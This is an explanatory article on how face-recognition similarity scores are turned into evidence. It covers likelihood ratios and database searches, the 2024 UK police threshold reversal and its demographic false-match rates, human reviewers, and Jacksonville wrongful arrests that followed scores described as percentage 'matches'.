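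The second ratio should compare how often the examiner would give this opinion for same-person and different-person pairs *that have this score*. Suppose the examiner reports strong support for 50% of all same-person pairs and 1% of all different-person pairs, a ratio of 50. Different people who score 0.50 look unusually alike, so among pairs with that score, the examiner might report strong support for 60% of same-person pairs and 10% of different-person pairs. The opinion then multiplies the score's likelihood ratio by only 6.

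| How the examiner reached the opinion | Factor it adds | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of what produced the score | 50 | 3 | 75% |
| Partly from the same features | 6 | 0.36 | 26% |
| By copying the score | 1 | 0.06 | 6% |

The last row shows the extreme case, in which an examiner sees the score and simply agrees with it. A partly influenced examiner would fall somewhere above that row. Hiding the score from the examiner rules out the last row but not the middle one.

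A laboratory could measure the overlap by having examiners rate, without seeing the scores, many pairs whose identities are known, then fit one formula to the ratings and scores together. As with averaging, it is hard to get enough ratings from each examiner.

### A suspect found by the search itself

The ratio of 600 compares the suspect with randomly chosen strangers. That is reasonable if the police found him through a fingerprint or a tip-off. If they found him by searching for the face with the highest score, a high score is what they would expect even if he is innocent.

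If one stranger in 10,000 scores at least 0.50 against the still, a search of 10,000 innocent people has a 63% chance of finding at least one who scores that high.

There are two equivalent ways to allow for the search. Suppose there is an even chance that the robber is in the gallery, and nothing but the search points to this man. The first way keeps the ratio of 600 but starts from the odds that he, among everyone in the gallery, was the robber. Those odds are 1 to 10,000, and multiplying them by 600 gives 0.06. The second way starts from the even chance that the robber is in the gallery, and compares the man with the top-ranked faces from searches for people who aren't there. After cancelling a factor that also applies to the true culprit, such a face is about 10,000 times as likely to score around 0.50 as a random stranger. That reduces the ratio to 0.06, and because the starting odds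 are even, the final odds are also 0.06. Both calculations ignore the chance that the robber was in the gallery but ranked lower, which would reduce the odds further.

Making both corrections would count the search twice, but the more likely mistake in court is to make neither. A jury that hears a likelihood ratio of 600 may assume the police already had good reason to suspect the man. If it starts from even odds, it will reach 600 to 1, when the true odds in this example are about 1 to 17. Evidence the police find afterwards, such as the stolen goods in his flat, can properly raise the odds.

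Look-alikes can inflate the ratio. In Geradts' tests, between 7% and 9% of look-alike pairs received a ratio above 100, whereas a well-calibrated system gives a ratio that high to no more than 1% of randomly chosen different-person pairs. The look-alikes were computer-generated, so the percentage might be different for the faces that a police search returns.

Jacquet and Champod consider using the top-ranked faces from a search as the reference population, and warn that this would make the likelihood ratio too low. That is true if the court keeps the same starting odds, but after a search those odds need to be based on the smaller group of faces too. They also propose giving detectives a preliminary ratio during the investigation, instead of an informal "match". This could stop detectives from overrating a weak score, provided the calculation accounts for how they found the suspect.

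### Which laboratories report these ratios

The Netherlands Forensic Institute is the clearest documented example. Its *Computer assists NFI experts in comparing faces in photographs* (2022) announced that its experts had begun using software to support their own comparisons. Security Management's *Computer helpt NFI-deskundigen bij gezichtsvergelijkingen op foto's* reports that the institute calculates the strength of the evidence from the two probabilities of the score, and that its reports now include both the expert's judgement and the software's result. The institute's *Automatic face comparison*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, adds that experts interpret the score and decide in each case whether the software is suitable.

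Reporting the two judgements separately avoids multiplying them, though a judge might still treat them as independent. The institute reports good agreement between its experts and the software. Some of that agreement must come from both being right, so it doesn't show how often they make the same mistakes.

Turning similarity scores into likelihood ratios for court is fairly new. In 2020, Jacquet and Champod wrote that only human experts carried out the face comparisons that might reach court. Geradts, who works at the Dutch institute, now says that casework increasingly reports scores as likelihood ratios, but he doesn't name other laboratories that do so. The Interpol review also describes widespread adoption, but its examples of score-based ratios for faces are research studies.

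Guidance has developed faster in Europe than in the United States. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommends likelihood ratios for reporting forensic evidence of all kinds. Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in a primer on the ENFSI guideline, noted that practice varied between countries and even within laboratories. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which drafts standards for face examiners, has concentrated on comparison by people. The overview in ASTM's *New Guide for Facial Comparison* omits recognition algorithms.

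### Words instead of numbers

Most examiners who don't calculate a ratio choose a phrase from a fixed scale. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Comparison Opinions* (2023), a proposed US standard, has five categories: strong support for different sources, support for different sources, inconclusive, support for a common source, and strong support for a common source. Strong support for a common source means that the observed features are "much more probable" if the images show the same person. The guide bans the word "identification" and doesn't attach numbers to the categories. Examiners who do give a number must describe the statistical model behind it.

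Examiners have good reasons to state their conclusions in words instead of numbers. They can compare faces that are partly covered or turned too far for the software, and can consider a scar that the software may ignore. Often no reference images match the case well enough to support a number, and a precise ratio based on the wrong images would be worse than an honest verbal conclusion. But OSAC acknowledges that there has been little research on whether examiners use its categories consistently or how jurors understand them.

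The phrases may also overstate the strength of the evidence. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, reanalysed examiners' answers from several tests with known identities. They assumed each answer reflects an underlying level of perceived support, estimated the distribution of that support for each pair of faces, and calculated likelihood ratios from the overall distributions for same-person and different-person pairs. In the 2018 and 2022 ENFSI tests, the highest ratio was about 50. For one pair with a ratio of about 10, the typical answer was "very strong support", which the test's scale equates with a ratio of 100 to 10,000.

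In the earlier example, the score brought the odds to 0.06. An independent opinion with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability to about 38%, but a court that took the scale's numbers literally would put it between 86% and 99.8%.

A direct count from Phillips and colleagues' 2018 test gives a similar result without the statistical model. Examiners gave their strongest "same person" rating in 158 of 684 same-person judgements (23%), compared with 0.9% of different-person judgements, as noted in the previous section. The likelihood ratio for that rating was therefore about 26. Because the 0.9% comes from only four errors, the true ratio could plausibly be between 10 and almost 100, but that is still far below what ENFSI's scale calls strong support.

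These ratios depend on the tests. In tests from two US providers, the highest ratios were 264 and 506. Pooling everyone's answers also hides individual differences, an objection Morrison raised to the team's earlier work on firearms. A very good examiner's "strong support" may therefore deserve more weight than the average examiner's. Aggadi and colleagues replied that they wanted to check the scales, not to supply ratios for particular examiners or cases.

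Many of the tests also used deliberately difficult pairs. Examiners' opinions appear weaker when the strangers look alike than when they are chosen at random, so the ratios may be too low for a suspect whom the police found through other evidence. Difficult pairs are the fairer comparison for a suspect who came from the top results of a face search.

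## The threshold on the UK police database and the errors it leaves to reviewers

A photo of the wrong person is more likely to reach a given similarity score for some groups of people than for others, so a single threshold can produce many more false matches for one group than for another. This happened on the database that UK police search for suspects. In 2024, police leaders raised the database's threshold to reduce the difference, but they reversed the change a month later because forces were getting fewer leads.

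### A higher threshold that lasted a month

The Police National Database lets forces across the UK share their records, including more than 19 million photographs of people in custody. Officers can search these photographs with a picture from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, buys Cognitec's search software for all the forces. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month.

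*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that earlier versions of the system, available to forces since 2014, were less accurate and had similar problems with bias. Home Office tests in 2022 found that the version introduced in a 2021 upgrade returned seven times as many correct matches. It also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups. In September 2024, police chiefs learned of a more thorough review by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which found that the system was more likely to suggest the wrong people when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under.

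The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave them little. The council reversed its decision the following month, although it acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias.

Ministers learned about the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office did not publish the laboratory's results until 4 December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had learned about the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

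### False matches at each setting

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets, in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs. The gallery had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteers' photographs came from a 2022 test of another company's software for London's Metropolitan Police. In 3,513 searches, the gallery also held another photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914, it didn't, so any face that scored above the threshold belonged to somebody else.

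| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong person returned, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

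The second column covers searches for people who were in the gallery, and the columns after it give the false positive identification rate for searches for people who were not in it. The widely reported rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people apply only at a threshold of 0.80. At that setting, the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women (0.1%), while the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. Searches for people over 41 hardly ever returned a wrong face, but 5.2% of searches for people in their twenties did.

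The difference in false positive rates between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be chance, but its exact size is very uncertain. The margin of error on the white rate of 0.04% suggests that a single volunteer out of 168 produced all of the white group's false positives. One more such volunteer could have halved the ratio. The ratio also shrinks as the threshold falls, with black people having over 100 times the white rate at 0.80 but only about four times at 0.70. However, the lower threshold produces more false positives for every group, and the gap between the two rates grows from about 5 percentage points to 39.

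At a very high threshold, ethnic groups differ in how often the system misses them rather than in how often it falsely matches them. At 0.90, nobody in the test got a false match, but the system found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use, but the Home Office says that at the police setting the system returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the gallery. If that figure comes from the same test, the threshold must be about 0.80 or lower, because at 0.85 the system found only 97.4% of them. The reported rates of 4.0% and 5.5% would then be near the bottom of the possible range.

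Rates on the real database will be different, because it holds about a hundred times as many photographs and its mix of people isn't balanced. If the mix follows the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, in which about 1% of those arrested were Black women and 13% were white women, the database would hold about six times as many Black women as the test gallery did and more than 80 times as many white women. If look-alikes also nearly always come from the same group, the formula given at the start for the effect of gallery size would raise the rate from 9.9% to roughly 50% for Black women and from 0.1% to roughly 8% for white women. The ratio between the two rates would therefore be much smaller than in the test. Blurred probe images complicate this further, because they tend to lower the scores of the right and wrong faces alike.

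### Who ends up on the list

A false match may make a suspect of the person whose custody photograph the software returns, but it usually does no harm to the person in the probe image. The laboratory therefore also counted whose photographs ranked first on lists that didn't contain the right person. It adjusted the results to show what would happen if the mix of people in the probe images matched the arrest figures.

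| | Searches that return a face | Black women among top faces | White men among top faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 4% | 47% |
| Threshold of 0.70 | 13% | 9% | 29% |

Without a threshold, 100 such searches would put a Black woman first about four times and a white man 47 times. A threshold of 0.70 reduces these numbers to about 1.2 and 3.8. The threshold protects both groups, but it protects white men much more, so Black women make up a larger share of the people still put first. Removing the threshold because this larger share looks like bias would expose more Black women to false suspicion.

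Who the police search for also matters. With equal numbers of probe images from each of the six groups, and at the same threshold, Black women made up 37% of the top faces instead of 9%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm does.

### How many real leads the higher threshold cost

The fall from 56% to 14% shows how many searches stopped returning any candidates, but not how many of the missing candidates were the right person. That second number is needed to tell whether the police gave up good leads or mostly got rid of bad ones.

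This estimate assumes that police images are as good as the laboratory's and that the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90, since the real settings are secret. At 0.90 there would be no false positives, so the 14% of searches that return faces would all have found the right person. At that setting the system finds 91.9% of the people who are in the gallery, so about 15% of all searches would be for someone in it. Going back to 0.80 would find only one more right person per 100 searches. Another 41 searches would start returning faces again, but only those of innocent people.

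Real police images are often much worse, and a high threshold then discards many correct matches. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of even Scottish custody photographs are unusable for forensic face recognition. In the experiments on degraded images described below, a threshold suited to good photographs missed two thirds of enrolled people when the probe image was moderately blurred, and nearly all of them when its resolution was very low. If most police stills are this poor, many of the discarded results could have been genuine leads.

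Forces could settle the question by counting how many of the searches that returned candidates only at the lower threshold led to an identification that other evidence confirmed. They would need good records to do this, but inspectors found in 2026 that forces don't always log their searches, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026).

The laboratory's table does show that each extra correct match comes with more false ones as the threshold falls. In 1,000 searches with good images, half of them for people in the gallery, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds the right person in eight more searches and adds wrong faces to about 12 lists that should be empty. Lowering it again to 0.75 finds the right person in two or three more searches and adds wrong faces to 52 more of those lists. Each further reduction would give the officers who review the results more work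 and more chances to pick an innocent person.

In 2025 the police inspectorate for England and Wales also urged forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition, and recommended searching any available image before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. An officer who has to run a search before closing a case will naturally prefer a system that returns a possible match.

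### The argument that trained operators check every result

The Home Office's defence is that no decision is left to the algorithm. A trained operator compares the faces, and if the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence. Results from the database count as intelligence, not evidence in court. After the laboratory's findings, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of these checks.

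The National Physical Laboratory tested only the software, so its report can't show whether the operators' checks work. At the error rates measured with a threshold of 0.80, 10,000 searches for white people who aren't in the gallery produce 4 lists with a wrong face, and 10,000 such searches for Black people produce 550. If each list has one wrong face and operators reject 80% of wrong faces from every group, they accept about one innocent person in the first case and 110 in the second. The checks would then remove most of the errors but leave the ratio between the groups unchanged. To remove the bias, operators would have to be much better at rejecting wrong faces from the groups that the software gets wrong most often. People usually find it harder to compare faces from ethnic groups other than their own, so operators who are mostly white might be worse at rejecting them.

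Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, questioned whether the technology is useful only if police accept its biases. He told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that wrong matches also waste police time. The police can reply that failing to identify a violent offender also harms people, but to support that argument they would need to know how many offenders the lower threshold found.

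According to the chiefs' council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. Nobody knows how many people they had questioned because of a wrong match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design". Forces may also miss some harm, since an innocent person who briefly becomes a suspect may never learn that a face search was the reason.

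### What changed in 2026

The inspectorate examined these checks in 2026 and published its findings on 11 November. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the report as saying that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, means searching with recorded images.) Some made too few other enquiries before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on the result. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings considerably weaken the Home Office's argument, because not every investigator follows the safeguard in the guidance.

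UK police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's account of the inspection. The share was 56% before the threshold went up in 2024. The two figures may not cover the same systems, but they give no sign that forces have moved back towards stricter settings.

The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports much better results with the same volunteers and a nearly identical gallery. No stranger scored above 3051 and no correct match scored below 3981, so any threshold between those scores gives no errors for any group in this test.

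Errors reappear at thresholds outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, 5.0% of searches for people not in the gallery returned a false match. The rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The differences between ethnic groups weren't statistically significant and were far smaller than Cognitec's. At a very strict threshold of 7727, the system missed about 10% of the Black women and 2% of the Asian men who were in the gallery.

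The perfect range may be narrower in practice, or may not exist. The highest-scoring stranger among 19 million photographs will probably score above 3051, and a blurred picture of the right person may score below 3981. The police could also choose a setting outside the range. In its *Summary* (2025) of the IDEMIA test, the Home Office says it will base the recommended settings on the laboratory's evidence and other sources, and that the police can consider changing them later as "a matter of operational policy". Forces that wanted more leads could therefore ask for a lower threshold again, as they did in 2024. The Home Office planned to begin operational testing in early 2026, but it's unclear whether the new service has replaced the old one.

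A newer algorithm doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups either. Biometric Update reports that Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between its 2018 and 2024 versions. But Singal (2026) found in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups persisted in NIST's September results.

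Outside supervision is increasing too. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the data protection regulator audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. The government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' findings. If the watchdog could see the threshold and had to be told about any change to it, another reversal could at least not stay secret for a year.

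### Fewer wrong faces that are harder to reject

A higher threshold also leaves the reviewer with wrong faces that are closer look-alikes, so people are more likely to accept them as matches. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* reports an October 2026 experiment that measured this effect with 801 untrained volunteers and four commercial algorithms.

The researchers compared photographs of 2,087 people with each algorithm and found the scores that would give false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These four scores divide the false matches into three bands. From each band, they took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people, leaving out twins. For each algorithm, they added three same-person pairs, chosen from the lowest-scoring ones above the one-in-a-million score.

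Each volunteer rated the 12 pairs from one algorithm on the seven-point scale from earlier. There was no time limit, but most finished within about ten minutes. They didn't see any scores or verdicts, since seeing these can shift a person's criterion for deciding that two faces match.

| False match rates at the edges of the band | Wrong pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
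| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

Volunteers did slightly worse in the middle band than in the easiest one, but much worse in the hardest. In the hardest band, they accepted about 17% of the wrong pairs from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth, even though all four algorithms were similarly accurate. These differences come from three pairs per algorithm, so they may not hold for other faces.

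At the strictest setting, the share of wrong pairs that people accepted more than doubled, while the share they detected fell by about an eighth. The paper confuses these two measures at one point, where it says that detection fell by more than half.

If a police force ran 10 million comparisons between different people, a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 would let through 10,000 wrong pairs. Of these, 9,000 would fall in the easiest band, 900 in the middle one, 90 in the hardest one, and 10 above all three. Nobody tested pairs from the last group, so the table is based on the assumption that reviewers accept 21% of them too.

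| False match rate | Wrong pairs sent to the reviewer | Wrong pairs the reviewer accepts | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | about 880 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 115 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 21 | 21% |

With the strictest threshold, the reviewer is more than twice as likely to accept a wrong pair they are shown, but accepts 98% fewer wrong pairs in total. Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings can increase the risk in police work. This is true for an innocent person whose face has passed the threshold, since the reviewer is less likely to clear them, but far fewer innocent people get that far. The reviewer's higher error rate is therefore a good reason to give the remaining cases to better reviewers rather than to lower the threshold.

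When police chiefs reversed their decision in 2024 and lowered the threshold, the change probably added many wrong faces that a trained operator could reject easily. Operators may therefore have rejected a larger share of wrong candidates than before while also accepting a larger number of them. A force that reported only the share rejected would seem to have improved.

The experiment used clear, front-facing photographs, and the algorithms missed at most 1% of same-person pairs at any of the settings. A strict threshold loses almost no leads with images like these, but it may lose most of them with blurred stills, which reviewers will also find harder to judge. The researchers expect trained examiners to do better than their volunteers, and everyone to do worse on pairs that pass even stricter thresholds, but they tested neither prediction. The volunteers also saw single pairs instead of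 the candidate lists that police operators see.

### Agreement between ten systems instead of a threshold

A threshold on the top score is meant to determine whether the person in the probe image is in the gallery at all. In an earlier paper, Pangelinan and colleagues proposed a way to determine this without using scores, and in July 2026 they tested it under a wider range of conditions in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*. An agency would run the same search on ten separately trained systems and treat the person as enrolled only if all ten rank the same identity first. Otherwise, it would treat them as absent.

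A correct match should rank first on every system, because all of them are analysing the same person's face. When the right person is missing from the gallery, each system returns the stranger who looks most similar by its own measure, and ten systems will often return different strangers. On clear images, the ten systems returned about four different people on average when the person wasn't in the gallery, and nearly always only one when the person was.

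The researchers tested the method on mugshots of nearly 13,000 Black men. They searched for 2,123 of these men, with or without the men's other photographs in the gallery. They used the original probe images, a blurred version, and two versions reduced to 18 by 18 and 14 by 14 pixels and then enlarged. These four sets of images and nine galleries of different sizes made 36 combinations.

They compared the method with two kinds of threshold. The fixed threshold was the best one for good images, and they used it throughout. The ideal threshold was the best one for each combination of image quality and gallery. No agency could use the ideal threshold, because finding it requires knowing in advance who is enrolled. The table gives the results for the gallery with two photographs of each man.

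| Probe image | Method | Enrolled people recognised as enrolled | Absent people recognised as absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Agreement of ten | 100% | 93.9% |
| Original | Fixed threshold | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | Agreement of ten | 84.2% | 96.7% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | Fixed threshold | 33.0% | 100% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | Ideal threshold | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Agreement of ten | 33.0% | 98.4% |
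| 14 × 14 pixels | Fixed threshold | 0.9% | 100% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Ideal threshold | 64.4% | 65.1% |

An ordinary threshold works better than the agreement method on good images, because all ten systems sometimes agree on the same stranger. On poor images, the fixed threshold rejects almost everybody, while the agreement method keeps many of the correct matches without any adjustment. Results for the blurred images were close to those for 18 by 18 pixels. The ideal threshold ranged from about 0.52 on the best images to 0.30 on the worst, so no single setting could have worked well on all images.

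On the poorest images, the method is about as accurate as the ideal threshold but makes different errors. Suppose police run 1,000 searches with 14-by-14-pixel faces, and half of the people are in the gallery. The ten systems agree on a face in 173 searches and are right in about 160 of them. The ideal threshold returns a face in 497 searches. For between 16% and 34% of the enrolled people it accepts, the top-ranked face is a stranger's, so about 210 to 270 of the faces it returns are right. The threshold finds more culprits, but it also returns well over 200 wrong faces, compared with about 13 when the ten systems must agree.

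An agency could choose a different balance by using fewer systems. In the gallery with one photograph per person, requiring only two systems to agree raised the share of enrolled people recognised at the lowest resolution from 28% to 52%, but the share of absent people recognised as absent fell from 98% to 75%. An agency that uses agreement still has to choose between more leads and fewer errors, but it doesn't have to guess how blurred the next image will be.

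The method might also reduce differences between demographic groups, since it doesn't apply the same threshold score to everybody. In earlier work, the researchers found smaller differences with this method than with thresholds, but they couldn't check this here because the test included only Black men.

It's far from certain that the method would work on the police database. The largest test gallery held about 52,000 photographs, while the police database holds 19 million. With that many faces, one look-alike may resemble the person in the probe image so closely that all ten systems pick him. The ten systems also had the same design and training photographs, and differed only in the random settings from which training began. Ten products from different companies might agree less often on the wrong person, but also less often on the right one. The researchers made the degraded images by blurring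 or shrinking good portraits, so they lacked the shadows, hats and odd angles of real camera footage.

Nobody has tested how well people review the wrong faces that ten systems all rank first. These faces may be unusually close look-alikes, so an operator could find them even harder to reject than the wrong faces that pass a strict threshold. An operator who knew that ten systems had agreed might also check less carefully.

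## Match percentages and wrongful arrests in Jacksonville

By late 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of their national database. American police had arrested at least 15 people after face searches pointed to the wrong person, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, filed for one of the men arrested. The Sheriff's Office in Jacksonville, Florida, played a part in his arrest and in at least two others. In two of the three cases, somebody described the similarity score as a percentage "match".

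### A photograph of a screen

Most of what follows about Robert Dillon comes from his lawsuit, which quotes police records. Its claims about what officers knew or failed to do are allegations, not court findings.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, which has its own police force, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning an officer used his phone to take two photographs of a computer screen showing the surveillance footage. In both, the man's face is blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images to neighbouring agencies. The complaint alleges that he sent these photographs instead of a copy of the video.

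On 15 December, Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed O'Connell the result of a face search. O'Connell noted that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". Dillon caught crabs for a living in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

O'Connell phoned him that afternoon. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell replied, "I'm convinced it's you." In January the restaurant's manager picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up of six. (Police have said that two witnesses identified him, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, but the complaint describes only the manager.)

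The case file then has no entries for six months. O'Connell applied for a warrant on 31 July 2024, and a judge signed it the next day. The table shows which evidence the judge received, according to the complaint.

| What O'Connell had | Did it depend on the search? | In the warrant application? |
|---|---|---|
| The "93% match" | Yes | Yes |
| The manager's choice from the line-up | Yes | Yes |
| Plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county from 1 to 3 November | No | No |
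| The manager had called the man a regular customer | No | No |
| Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | No | No |
| Dillon had denied it and described his scar | No | No |

Both items that pointed to Dillon came from the search, and the judge saw none of the evidence that pointed away from him. Some of that evidence was weak, because guilty people also deny things and plate readers don't cover every road. If the readers recorded one of Dillon's vehicles on 60% of visits (an invented figure), finding no record would be 2.5 times as likely if he had stayed away as if he had visited, which would cut the odds that he had visited by more than half. The manager's remark was stronger evidence, because few people regularly go to a McDonald's 300 miles from home.

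O'Connell could also have checked whether the man in the footage had a scar. According to the complaint, O'Connell never looked for older footage of this regular customer, which might have shown his face more clearly. The man seems to have ordered online or by phone, so the restaurant may have had his payment details.

Police arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days later, on 24 October, though the figure in the complaint is 69. It took him nearly a year to get the arrest expunged.

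### A car sale 400 miles away

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville told police he had bought a car in a supermarket car park and then learned that it was stolen. The Sheriff's Office had surveillance video and a copy of the seller's fake identity card. Its report says investigators used facial recognition to compare the footage with a photograph of Jalil Richardson, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom*. Richardson's wife says an officer told her that her husband "came back as close as 85%" and that this was why he had charged him.

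Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards show he was at work there, nearly 400 miles away, when the sale took place. He says no investigator contacted him to ask whether he had been in Florida. He learned about the warrant only when he called the police to his home about something else. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 50 in Jacksonville.

Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* reports that Richardson's lawyer showed the time sheets to the police, but neither they nor the prosecutors were satisfied. Prosecutors dropped all the charges in May 2026. By then Richardson had lost his job and his home.

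The Sheriff's Office says facial recognition only suggested a possible suspect and did not decide the case. The buyer and his brother, who had both spent about 30 minutes with the seller, then each picked Richardson from a line-up. A judge later found probable cause, the standard for an arrest, which requires much less than proof of guilt.

This was stronger evidence than the police had against Dillon, since the restaurant manager had been busy working and hadn't heard everything the man said to the girl. But both witnesses chose from line-ups that included Richardson because the software had found him. A look-alike found this way can fool honest witnesses, as the next section explains. The time cards were evidence that didn't depend on Richardson's appearance.

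### The man called "Nick"

The third man appears in news reports only as "Nick". According to Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, he is a 38-year-old father from Jacksonville, and the arrest cost him $45,000. A court also separated him from his daughter for a time.

The lead officer in a police sting against people who approach children online, a Jacksonville deputy, arrested and interrogated a man for soliciting a child online and for unlawful use of a two-way communication device. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, reports that he had committed neither crime and that the deputy had relied on facial recognition instead of investigating fully. A judge later ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should also have been expunged survived.

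The deputy declined to discuss the case. Local prosecutors did not add her to their "Brady List" of officers whose honesty as witnesses is in doubt. Their spokesman said officers generally go on the list for dishonesty or an arrest, "not for mistakes". Webster-Bass agrees that the deputy wasn't dishonest. A defence lawyer in the deputy's next case therefore won't learn from the list that she once relied too heavily on a face search.

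### How a score became a "93% match"

The software in Dillon's case may have displayed the number 93 as a similarity score, not a probability. The problem began when somebody added the word "match" after the number, which made it sound like a probability.

The complaint blames Walters for the phrase "93% match", but it quotes O'Connell's notes rather than the email, so it's unclear which of them first called the result a match. O'Connell copied the phrase into the warrant application, where a judge could easily have taken it to mean the chance of error was only 7%.

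The complaint alleges that Walters didn't tell O'Connell how many candidates the search had returned or how they had scored, and there is no sign that O'Connell asked. Without that information, he couldn't tell whether Dillon had scored well above the other candidates or only slightly above them.

A search of a large gallery is more likely to return several people with similar scores. Dillon's original lawsuit, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), said that Walters had used FACES, a database run by the Pinellas County sheriff and shared by police across Florida. FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one stranger's photograph in a million scored as high as Dillon's, a search of that many images would return nearly 40 photographs of the wrong people. The amended complaint no longer says which system Walters used or names the Pinellas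 sheriff as a defendant.

In defending Richardson's arrest, the Sheriff's Office added to the confusion by calling the similarity score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". A score can measure how similar two patterns are without being a probability. Atlanta Black Star then reported that the software had matched Richardson "with 85 percent accuracy". This is a different mistake, because accuracy describes how often a system is right over many searches.

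There is no reason to think the 93% match was stronger evidence than the 85% match. The two searches used different images and were more than a year apart, possibly on different products or versions. Action News Jax asked the Sheriff's Office what percentage its investigators consider reliable, and the office said it was working on an answer.

### What the analyst could have written

A more useful report would describe the search and leave out the word "match". In Dillon's case it might have read like this, with invented details about the candidates and the reviewer:

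> I searched the gallery with a photograph of a computer screen. The face is blurred, turned away and partly in shadow. The system returned 50 candidates. Candidate 1 scored 93, and the next five scored between 90 and 92. These scores are not probabilities. A reviewer who had not seen the scores compared candidate 1 with the image and could not reach a conclusion. This result is a lead, and it does not identify anyone or justify an arrest.

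O'Connell would have seen that five other people scored almost as high, and that a person who compared the faces wasn't convinced. He would also have read an instruction to look for evidence elsewhere. If he had attached the full report to the warrant application, the judge would have seen the same warnings.

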